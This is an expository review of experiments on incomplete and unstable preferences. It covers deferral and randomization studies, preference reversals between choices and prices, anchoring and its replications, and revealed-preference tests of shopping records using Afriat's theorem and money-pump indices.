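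Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that forced choice can also make people's answers circular even when their preferences are not. If the woman cannot compare the teaching job (T) with the law job (L), her only preference is for L+, the law job with an extra €500, over L. If she has to choose, she might pick T over L+, L+ over L, and L over T, but only her pick of L+ over L expresses a preference.

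Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that choices can in principle distinguish a torn person from an indifferent one. By the small-improvement argument, a woman who is indifferent between T and L will take neither once L+, a slightly better version of L, is available. If she is torn, she will no longer take L but would still be willing to take T. To apply this test, an observer must know every option she would be willing to take from a list, and a single pick reveals only one of them.

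Experimenters have given people ways not to choose. If an "I don't know" button has no consequences, people have no reason to use it carefully. But if it has consequences, some people may press it because they like the consequences rather than because they are unsure.

| Way of not choosing | What happens next | Why someone who can rank the options might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the choice for a fee | She chooses later | She hopes to learn more, or wants to put off thinking |
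| Leave the choice to an algorithm | It chooses for her, using her other answers | She wants to save effort, and one missing answer hardly matters |
| Mix the options | A random device chooses | She enjoys randomizing, or wants to hedge |
| Report a range of values | A random device chooses within the range | She wants to express how sure she is of her best guess |

### Paying to postpone

The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither because he could not decide between them, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they are allowed not to choose. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm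 not choosing now". At the end, a computer drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four received the headset. Winners who had postponed their choice paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

About 35% of the people who could postpone did so at least once, and those people postponed on nearly half the menus on average. Among everyone who could postpone, 71% made choices entirely consistent with some ranking of the headsets, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled their two experiments.

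The gap in consistency is also smaller than it looks, because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. The corrected figures were 61% for people who could postpone and 57% for people who could not.

Other results also suggest that some participants were torn. People who postponed scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among those who had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. When people could postpone, the most indecisive third were as consistent as the rest. In a model of incomplete preferences, a person chooses only when one headset is better than all the others on the menu. This model explained the behaviour of about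 80% of those who postponed better than a single ranking did, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly.

But people also postpone for other reasons. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed choosing from a menu with only one headset, although postponing could only cost them money. The researchers excluded them, leaving 86 people in that group. Participants in the first experiment also knew that they could try on the headsets before finally choosing, so they may have postponed to learn more about them. The second experiment removed this reason to postpone, and people postponed about as often.

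Learning may explain part of the difference in consistency. The people who had to choose became more consistent as they went along, and excluding everyone's first five decisions reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 8. In a third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, the ability to postpone did not significantly affect overall consistency.

### Leaving the choice to an algorithm

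Declining to choose had a different consequence in Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022). Over 1,300 people took part online, 639 of them in the main version. They compared gambles whose payout depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank them equally, or say they did not know their ranking.

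The payment worked as follows:

1. The researchers used each person's rankings to estimate her preferences, and left out the pairs she said she did not know how to rank.
2. They took two gambles from a question she had not answered.
3. They predicted from the estimate which one she would prefer, and she received that gamble.

A person who wants a good prediction should therefore answer when she has a preference and decline when an answer would mislead the algorithm.

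In the main sample, 39% of participants declined to choose at least once in 50 comparisons. But participants declined only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever declined did so for only about three pairs each. The share who ever decline depends on how many questions they get. If everyone would decline just one pair in a hundred, about 39% would decline at least once in 50 questions.

In another version, with 200 new participants, 76% declined at least once in five comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti describe these options as more complex, but the descriptions given to participants also left out information. In one pair, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb and an undisclosed amount, different for each gamble, if it was. For this pair, 36% said they did not know. Two other pairs described the payments with formulas containing undisclosed amounts, and about half of participants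 declined each of those. The 76% shows that people will decline when they lack the information they need, but it does not measure how often they cannot compare options they understand.

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked why people declined. Nearly half the participants were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43% of them declined at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers stated the odds, 37% declined. Uncertain beliefs therefore explain little of the incompleteness. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of it to people's uncertainty about how much risk they like, which more information about the odds would not resolve.

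Each participant also made the same 50 comparisons without the option to decline or rank the gambles equally. Of the cases that could reveal an intransitivity, 4.0% did so under forced choice, compared with 1.7% when people could decline. The 1.7% counts only strict preferences, and including cycles that involve indifference raises it to 3.3%. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the same person had called equal or unrankable. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that incompleteness and indifference can explain about a third of the violations.

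This overstates their role, because 22% of the transitive cases also involved such a pair. The figures imply that forced choices violated transitivity about 5% of the time when such a pair was involved and 3.7% of the time otherwise. Lowering the first rate to the second would eliminate fewer than a tenth of the violations.

Nielsen and Rigotti go further and count reversals as incompleteness, which they call "indirectly revealed." When people ranked one gamble above another in the free version, they chose the other one in the forced version 14% of the time. Because 95% of people reversed at least one ranking, Nielsen and Rigotti say that up to 98% may have incomplete preferences. Their main evidence is that people reversed their rankings more often on the pairs that others more often declined to rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment.

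Ordinary mistakes could produce almost the same figures. By the formula behind Birnbaum's true-and-error model, someone with a complete and stable ranking who errs in 7.6% of her answers will reverse 14% of them. Over about 45 rankings, she will almost certainly reverse at least one. Errors of that size are plausible, because even when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time. Errors are also most likely on hard pairs, where people would decline most often. So the 95% is weak evidence of incompleteness, and Nielsen and Rigotti say they cannot rule out preferences that vary at random.

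The answers people gave directly are more credible, though participants had only a weak incentive to answer carefully, because they knew little about the algorithm and one answer out of 50 can hardly change its prediction. However, 91% of those who never declined said they had always preferred one gamble, and two different algorithms gave similar results. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that, for simple gambles, forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well.

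### Telling indifference from indecision

People may call two gambles equal when they are torn between them, or say they are torn when they find the gambles equal. Nielsen and Rigotti tested this by asking participants to compare a gamble with itself. 93% called the two equal, and fewer than 1% said they did not know. The gambles that people called unrankable also differed more from each other than the ones they called equal, which fits the idea that small trade-offs are easier than large ones. People took longest to say they did not know, 10.5 seconds against 8.8 for a preference. That difference is not quite significant, but it counts against the idea that they declined to save effort.

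Participants rated two different gambles as equally good in 4.5% of comparisons, more often than they declined to choose. Exact indifference should be rare, since adding a few cents to either gamble would end it. Some people who answered "the same" probably meant that the gambles were too close to call.

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let people choose more than one option, which provides the information that Eliaz and Ok's test requires. He showed 138 participants 50 menus of gift-card pairs worth £20 each and let them select as many pairs as they liked. If a participant had selected everything on the menu drawn for payment, she received one of the pairs at random. If she had selected only some, she could later choose freely among those, but lost money if she switched to one she had left out. Someone with a single ranking should therefore select everything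 only if all the pairs are equally good to her.

For 100 of the 138 participants, a single ranking with ties allowed fitted all but at most 15 of their 50 choices. Most of those 100 had at least one tie, and the average was more than three. An experimenter who recorded only one choice per menu would have mistaken those ties for preferences. But someone who could not compare the options might also select several of them, so an apparent tie may be incomparability instead.

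### Choosing a random mixture

In other experiments people could let chance decide. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) repeatedly offered people a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours and a lottery with a known chance of winning, which rose from one question to the next. Each time, people could take the bet, take the lottery or have a random device choose between them.

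The design distinguishes between two people from the earlier sections who both think the chance of drawing a black ball is between 20% and 47%. A person with Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case preferences values the bet on black at 20%. If she is offered a 30% lottery instead, she takes it, because a coin toss between the lottery and the bet is worth only 25% to her. She has no reason to mix except when the lottery offers exactly 20%. A person with Bewley's incomplete preferences cannot rank the bet against any lottery between 20% and 47%, so she may mix for any lottery in that range.

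Half the participants randomized between the options more than once. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that about half of all participants behaved as Bewley's model predicts. They also conclude that misperceived probabilities, mistakes and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern.

However, a taste for randomizing might explain it. In experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, many people were willing to pay a small sum to have their choice made at random. Someone who is merely torn between the options has no reason to do that. Cettolin and Riedl ran a follow-up in which mixing sometimes cost money. Of the people who mixed repeatedly, half were never willing to pay for it and about a third always were. If mixing was as common in the follow-up, only about a quarter of all participants were repeated mixers who would not pay. Even they may have liked mixing, but not enough to pay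 the fee.

### Two ranges and a mixture

Unwillingness to pay is indirect evidence of incompleteness. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, instead worked out what people with complete preferences could possibly answer, and looked for answers outside that set. In each of 12 rounds, 218 Toronto students saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Everyone wants the money, so the only thing that can be incomplete is a student's beliefs about which shape is larger. Each round had three questions:

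1. For a bet on the left shape, she sets a lower and an upper limit between 0% and 100%, and may make them equal. A computer then draws a known chance of winning. If it is above her upper limit, she gets that chance. If it is below her lower limit, she gets the bet. If it is in between, a coin toss decides.
2. She does the same for the right shape.
3. She bets on one shape, or chooses the odds with which a random device picks the bet for her.

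Someone who thinks the left shape has a 60% chance of being larger should answer 60% for the left and 40% for the right, and then bet on the left. Someone with worst-case preferences also gives one number for each shape, but the two numbers may add up to less than 100%.

Now suppose a student reports a range from 45% to 55% for both shapes. If she can rank all the options, her answers lead to a contradiction:

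- When the known chance is 55%, she accepts a coin toss between that chance and the bet on the left. So the toss is at least as good to her as a 55% chance. The same is true of the right.
- If she likes hedging, or at least does not mind it, a second coin toss to decide between these two tosses is also at least as good as a 55% chance.
- The combination gives her the 55% chance half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so together they are worth a 50% chance.
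- Overall she wins 52.5% of the time. She would have to find a 52.5% chance of $30 at least as good as a 55% chance, which nobody does who wants the money.

If she cannot rank the options, there is no contradiction, because she can accept the toss without finding it at least as good. The argument uses only a weak form of transitivity and rules out every complete preference of a person who does not mind hedging. Halevy and colleagues also test a narrower class, which includes worst-case preferences and their best-known generalizations. For preferences in this class, mixing two options with a known chance affects their ranking in the same way whatever that chance is, and the two upper limits cannot add up to more than 100%.

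The third question adds further checks. In both classes, a student who bets entirely on the left must have a lower limit of at least 50% for it. If she gives the left a 75% chance or less, her lower limit for it must be at most 50%.

Students gave single numbers for both shapes in 59% of rounds, and nearly all of these answers fitted expected utility with one set of probabilities. They reported at least one range in the other 41%. Of those rounds, 90% contradicted the narrower class (more than a third of all rounds) and 43% contradicted the broader one (about a sixth of all rounds). More rounds contradicted the broader class because of the third question than because of the ranges alone. Most students (73%) contradicted the broader class at least once, and 42% did so in three or more rounds.

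Two of the rounds show the difference between indifference and indecision. Students compared two squares in one round and two rectangles in the other, with almost identical areas in each pair. With the squares, half of the students answered 50% for both shapes, and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, where they had to weigh height against width, 18% answered 50% for both and 54% gave a range. Counting correct bets would not have revealed this difference, because students were about equally good at picking the larger shape, at 58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles.

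The design addresses several rival explanations. Students answered all three questions on one page, so their preferences are unlikely to have changed between questions. If the only obstacle were the effort of thinking, a student would think for as long as it was worthwhile and then prefer one bet, so she would not report a range. If she instead found it stressful to commit herself, she should have reported ranges throughout, but the same students gave ranges in some rounds and single numbers in others. They also took longer on the rounds in which their answers contradicted complete preferences.

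The weakest part of the experiment is the incentive to report ranges truthfully. When students reported a range, it was about 27 percentage points wide on average. A student who has one best guess in the middle of such a range, but reports the range to show how unsure she is, lowers her chance of winning by less than one percentage point, which is worth under 30 cents. Halevy and colleagues note that the reports for the two shapes mirrored each other, as Bewley's model predicts. A student who believes the left shape has a 50% to 70% chance should report 30% to 50% for the right, so that the four limits average 50%. In 51% of the rounds with a range, the four limits averaged between 49% and 51%. But a student whose best guess is 60%, and who uses the range to show how unsure she is, would report the same numbers.

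The third question provides better evidence, because someone with a best guess of 60% who mixes the bets equally lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points, worth $3. Students mixed in 91% of the rounds with a range. When the best guess is close to 50%, though, mixing costs almost nothing.

Halevy and colleagues could detect only incomplete beliefs, while Nielsen and Rigotti found that beliefs mattered little and tastes a good deal. The results are compatible, because someone may be unsure both which rectangle is larger and how much risk she likes. But careers in teaching and law differ much more than two gambles for money do. If people decline more often as options become less alike, as they did with Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, the share of pairs of jobs that people can't compare could be far above 3%, though none of these experiments measured it.

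## Experiments in which the way of asking changes the preference

An assistant can learn the flat-hunter's preferences by asking which of two flats she would rather have or how much rent she would pay for each. If she has one utility function, her answers to both questions must rank the flats in the same order. The stability assumption includes this requirement, but around 1970 psychologists found pairs of options that people ranked one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when naming prices.

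### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payout. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest prize and the "$ bet" a lower probability of a large one. In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money was at stake. For every pair in which they had chosen the P bet, 127 students (73%) put the higher price on the $ bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 83% of students never showed it.

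In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They chose from each pair three times and priced each bet three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six of them made the predicted reversal whenever they had chosen the P bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later published an interview with a student who had given these answers:

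| | $ bet | P bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36 chance of 1,600 points | 35/36 chance of 400 points |
| Otherwise | Lose 150 points | Lose 100 points |
| Average payout | 385 points | 386 points |
| His three selling prices | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |

His selling price should be the sum that is exactly as good to him as the bet. By his final prices, the $ bet is as good as 550 points, which is better than 400 points, which is as good as the P bet. He should therefore prefer the $ bet, but he chose the P bet every time. The argument uses only transitivity and the assumption that he has the same preferences in both tasks, so unusual attitudes to risk cannot rescue him. He is also open to a money pump. Someone could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer. (A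 later section looks at how people react when an experimenter points this out.)

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether noise could explain the reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favour the P bet, d the share in which both favour the $ bet, b the share in which he chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite contradiction. Then

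(ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c) = p(1 − p),

whatever the error rates are. The right-hand side can never exceed 0.25. In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, which gives 0.29. The other experiments also gave more than 0.25, so no value of p fits.

The test assumes that a person makes errors equally often whichever bet he truly prefers, which may not be true when he sets prices. Nobody would ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, but a careless price for a bet that might pay $16 can be far too high. Such errors would mostly raise the price of bets with the larger prize, so they would still be a bias that comes from the method.

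Lichtenstein and Slovic think these reversals happen because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point and focus more on the probabilities. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above the average payout for the $ bets and 7 cents below it for the P bets. Other students, who named the most they would pay to play, bid slightly below the average payout for both kinds of bet and reversed less often.

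The same students' prices and choices also depended on different features of the bets. Across 49 pairs, more students priced the $ bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the P bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had no relation to their choices (−0.03). The difference in possible losses strongly affected their choices (0.82) but not their prices. One student in the roulette experiment said that he had looked at the odds when choosing but not when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

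In the first experiment, the students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 3.10 when they chose the P bet and later contradicted themselves, and 3.06 when they were consistent, so they were not simply indifferent.

### Attempts to remove the reversals

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Economists still had reasons to doubt the reversals, because participants might not take imaginary bets seriously or might misunderstand the pricing task. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible explanations and designed experiments to rule out the ones that would make the reversals unimportant to economics. The reversals persisted. People who had chosen the P bet priced the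 $ bet higher a little over half the time when nothing was at stake, and about 70% of the time when they played for money.

A later objection concerned how experimenters elicit prices. To encourage honest pricing, they usually draw a random offer. If the offer is at least the stated price, the participant sells at the offer. Otherwise he plays the bet. If a bet is worth 400 points to him and he asks for 550, he may miss an offer of 500, so asking 400 seems best. But in 1987 Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that this reasoning depends on the independence axiom, which many people violate in Allais's problems. Someone with stable and transitive preferences who violates the axiom could therefore name prices that contradict his choices. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reversals were very common in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which had no random offers.

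Markets reduced preference reversals more than payments did. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) varied incentives, repetition and feedback inside and outside markets, and Collins and James (2015) credit it with reducing the reversals. However, people in these auctions also adjusted their bids towards the market price. They may have learned what the bets were worth to them or copied one another.

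### Matching and framing

Reversals also occur without gambles. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment in which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to compare a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year with a partial clean-up for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the two programmes, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing value to make the programmes equally good. For example, someone who says that a complete clean-up for $500,000 is as good as a partial one for $250,000 must prefer the partial one when the complete one costs $750,000. Their answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

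Assuming the two groups were alike, at least 36% of people would have contradicted themselves if asked both questions. Tversky and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call prominence. People give more weight to the feature they consider more important, here the pollution, when they choose than when they match.

Changing only the wording of a choice can reverse the majority's preference. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option. No utility function over the number of survivors fits both majority choices.

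In 2014 a group of laboratories called Many Labs repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at a little over half its original size. Both answers could be rational if people took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400, because the two certain options would then differ. But if that defence is allowed, an observer can't be sure which question people thought they were answering.

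### Arbitrary starting points

In the experiments above, the questions differed in ways that might plausibly matter. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked whether a plainly irrelevant number could also change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Someone whose number ended in 25 considered a price of $25. Each student then stated the most she would pay. A random device decided which of the two answers would determine a real purchase, so both mattered. These are the average maximum prices for four of the products:

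| Students' social security numbers | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Psychologists call a number that influences a judgement in this way an anchor. Students with numbers in the highest fifth offered about three times as much as those in the lowest fifth. Yet both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Over 95% of students ranked these pairs the same way. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people's valuations are sensibly ordered around an arbitrary starting point.

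These experiments suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a woman would pay something between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If asked whether she would pay $25, she could say yes or no to either. If she says yes to the average wine, she will also say yes to the rare one and will price both above $25. Someone who remembered all her choices and respected transitivity would never contradict herself, even if her first choice was arbitrary. So consistent choices do not prove that a preference existed before the first question.

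Students might try to guess a product's market price, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant noise. After 132 participants heard a sample, one group considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another for 50 cents, and a third for no particular sum. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for each of several sounds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

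Another 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a different sum before each, either 10, 50 and 90 cents or the same sums in reverse. Those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who began with 90 cents asked for 63. Everyone had seen all three sums by the third sound, so the order should not have mattered if the students had treated the sums as information about a fair price.

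### How well the anchoring results replicate

Later experiments on how anchors affect valuations had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found no significant effect for any of six items. Other studies found none for sports cards or peanuts. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated the original experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a weaker effect than it had.

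Maniadis and colleagues also explain why a first result deserves caution. Suppose that one in ten of the ideas researchers test is true, and that a test gives a significant result for 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 80 true and 45 false ones will produce a significant result, so only 64% of significant results are correct. One successful independent replication raises this to about 97%.

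The same calculation shows that some failed replications are only weak evidence against an effect. If a replication had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and found nothing, the probability that the effect is real falls from 64% to 27%. If it had only a 40% chance, the probability falls to 53%. Uri, Joe and Leif make a related objection to Maniadis and colleagues in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada. They argue that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones, and that Maniadis and colleagues were wrong to call them a failure to replicate.

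Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that anchors generally affect what people will pay, though less than the first experiments suggested. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of numerical judgements of every kind, finds an average difference of 0.83 standard deviations across 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors. The difference remains large after correction for publication bias, but it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when participants have an incentive to be accurate.

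Both conditions apply to the social security experiment, so the threefold differences it found, with about 11 students per group, are probably overestimates. The evidence is much stronger for anchors that people might take as a hint, such as a suggested price. Someone who follows a hint may still have a preference, but a person who is sure what a keyboard is worth to her would have little use for a hint.

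### Constructed or discovered preferences

Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while they answer a question, so the method of asking helps determine the answer. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further, arguing that people may not reliably know even whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Plott, who had failed to remove the reversals in 1979, argued instead in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out which choices satisfy them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, the flat-hunter may not realize how much she hates traffic noise until she has slept beside a main road.

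Both views predict that early answers will be erratic and later ones will settle down, but they differ about where the answers settle. Suppose two groups begin with anchors of 10 cents and $1 for the same sound. If people discover their preferences, practice should bring both groups to the same average price. If people construct their preferences, the groups may settle on different prices.

Ariely and colleagues ran a version of this test with 53 students in eight small auctions. Within each auction the bids moved closer together over nine rounds, but the auctions with different anchors did not converge. The average payment for listening to a sound was 59 cents after the high anchor and 8 cents after the low one. This favours the view that preferences are constructed, but nine rounds is not much practice, and the stakes were small. The students also saw one another's bids, which may have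 kept each group near its starting point.

Preference reversals became less common in Grether and Cox's markets, which favours the view that people discover their preferences, though here too participants may have copied other people's bids. A better test would hide those bids, let participants practise only naming prices, and then ask them to choose between the bets. If Plott is right, their choices should agree with their practised prices, and both should match those of people who started from a different anchor. If participants had only learned to repeat a price, their choices might still contradict it.

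Plott's hypothesis is also of little help with decisions that people rarely repeat. Someone who chooses a career once or twice gets little of the practice that is supposed to reveal her preference.

### No preference, or a biased measurement

These results are consistent with people having preferences before anyone asks, just as a room has a temperature even when two thermometers disagree. The student in the roulette experiment may have valued the $ bet at 380 points all along and overstated its price by 170 because he started from the 1,600 he might win. In that case his choices reflected his preferences correctly, and the bias was only in his prices.

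He may equally have valued it at 550 points and paid too much attention to the odds when choosing. Both accounts fit his answers exactly, and neither method is clearly the right one to judge the other by. If each method had a fixed bias, researchers could estimate it from some bets and predict a person's answers about others. But accurate predictions would not show that the person had a preference before being asked, because someone without one who always adjusts downwards from the prize would be just as predictable.

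Cailloux and Destercke draw the stronger conclusion, since they count a ranking as a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes of context. They acknowledge that theorists can keep completeness by considering only one way of asking, as some do by studying choices and ignoring prices. But someone then has to decide which method counts, and the student's two rankings give no guidance on that. (A later section considers whether the rankings that survive every way of asking are enough to rebuild a utility function.)

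Another experiment by Ariely and colleagues suggests that people can have a fairly stable idea of which experiences are worse without any settled idea of how much money would make up for them. In the experiment, 90 students named the payment they would accept to hear an unpleasant sound. The half with the higher social security numbers asked for an average of $5.76, and the half with the lower numbers asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The social security numbers had no detectable effect on that ranking, though with only 90 students the experiment could have missed a small one.

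## Purchase records and repeated surveys

The anchors and reversals in the last section arise when an experimenter asks a question. Shoppers choose without anyone asking them, and supermarkets record what they buy and what it costs. Economists can test whether such a record fits any utility function.

### Contradictory baskets

Suppose a woman spends €10 a week on apples and bread, and prices change from one week to the next.

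| | Apples, per kilo | Bread, per loaf | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 2 kilos, 4 loaves | €10 | €8 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 4 kilos, 2 loaves | €10 | €8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and kept €2. If she always prefers more to less, she must like the week 1 basket better. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and had money left over, so she must like the week 2 basket better. No fixed utility function fits both purchases.

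The same reasoning covers longer records. Her purchase shows that she finds a basket at least as good as any other that cost no more at the time, and better than any other that cost less. The forbidden pattern is a chain in which she finds each basket at least as good as the next, and the last one better than the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record fits some utility function that increases with every good exactly when it contains no such cycle. (Without the word "increases" the theorem would be empty, because a person who is indifferent to everything could buy anything.)

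The proof looks for a utility uₜ for each week's basket and a positive number λₜ, the extra utility that one more euro would have given her that week. For every two weeks s and t, they must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t).

In the example this requires both u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. If a record has no forbidden cycle, suitable numbers exist. We can also use them to assign a utility to a basket she never bought, by evaluating the right-hand side at that basket for every week and taking the lowest result.

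The theorem yields only an ordinal utility, because choices between riskless baskets contain no information about preferences over gambles. The test also checks two assumptions at once, since a shopper can fail it if her preferences are circular or if they changed from one week to the next.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A long record rarely passes the test exactly, as *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) notes, so economists measure how far it falls short. Afriat's efficiency index allows for some waste. At an index of 0.95, for example, we infer that the shopper preferred her purchase to another basket only if that basket cost at most 95% of what she spent. The index is the highest such fraction at which no forbidden cycle remains. The money-pump index instead adds up what she would have saved at each step of the cycle by buying the next basket, and divides the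 total by her spending. Suppose there are two baskets, and each cost €8 in one week and €10 in the other, when she bought it. A trader who bought both at €8 and sold them to her at €10 would make €4 on her €20.

Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose a third measure, the lowest cost of breaking every cycle in the record. They apply it to a large panel of households and argue that, unlike earlier measures, it responds to both the number and severity of the contradictions.

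A second shopper helps compare the three. In week 1 she buys the same basket as the first woman. In week 2 she buys 3.5 kilos of apples and 3 loaves, which would have cost €9.50 at week 1 prices.

| Measure of departure | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus Afriat's index | 20% | 5% |
| Money-pump index | 20% | 12.5% |
| Minimum cost, as a share of spending | 10% | 2.5% |

Afriat's index depends only on the smallest adjustment that breaks a cycle, so the second shopper scores as nearly consistent even though she passed up a €2 saving in week 2. The two older indices differ more as cycles get longer.

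### Choosing from budgets in an experiment

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the test on 1,182 adults from a Dutch panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. A draw with equal odds then decided which account would pay, and participants received real money for one round, at four points to the euro.

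Of the 1,182 participants, 22.8% made no contradictory choices, and 45.2% scored above 0.95 on Afriat's index, a common threshold for near-consistency. Choi and colleagues report in their appendix that the average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. The average was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for people over 64. On average, about 22 of a participant's 25 choices fitted a single utility function.

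Some high scores mean little, since a participant who puts every point in the blue account in every round scores a perfect 1, even though the red account would often have given her more points at the same odds. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the colours were swapped. Someone who cares only about money and its chances should be as consistent in the combined record as in the original, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Like the students in Birnbaum's experiment who preferred a sure $8 to a lottery that paid at least $8, some people chose consistently on the basis of something other than what they would win.

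The experiment also provides little evidence about circular preferences, because it had only two goods. With two goods, every forbidden cycle contains two baskets that directly contradict each other. A person with fixed but circular preferences would pass the test, as long as each budget had one division of points she preferred to all others. The contradictions Choi and colleagues found are therefore more likely to come from errors or from preferences that shifted between rounds.

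Among households with similar incomes and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. The scores therefore seem to reflect a lasting difference between people, at least in how well they handle decisions about money, and not just mouse errors.

### Supermarket records

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied the purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city over 104 weeks. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and checked each household for revealed-preference cycles among two, three or four baskets. About 80% of households (396) had at least one. The typical money-pump index, the share of spending that someone could extract by exploiting a cycle, was about 6%, or $12.80 out of average monthly food spending of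 $213.

Of those 396 households, 395 had two baskets that directly contradicted each other, and the other had only a longer cycle. We would expect this if most contradictions come from imprecise shopping, changing tastes or bad data, and few from stable circular preferences.

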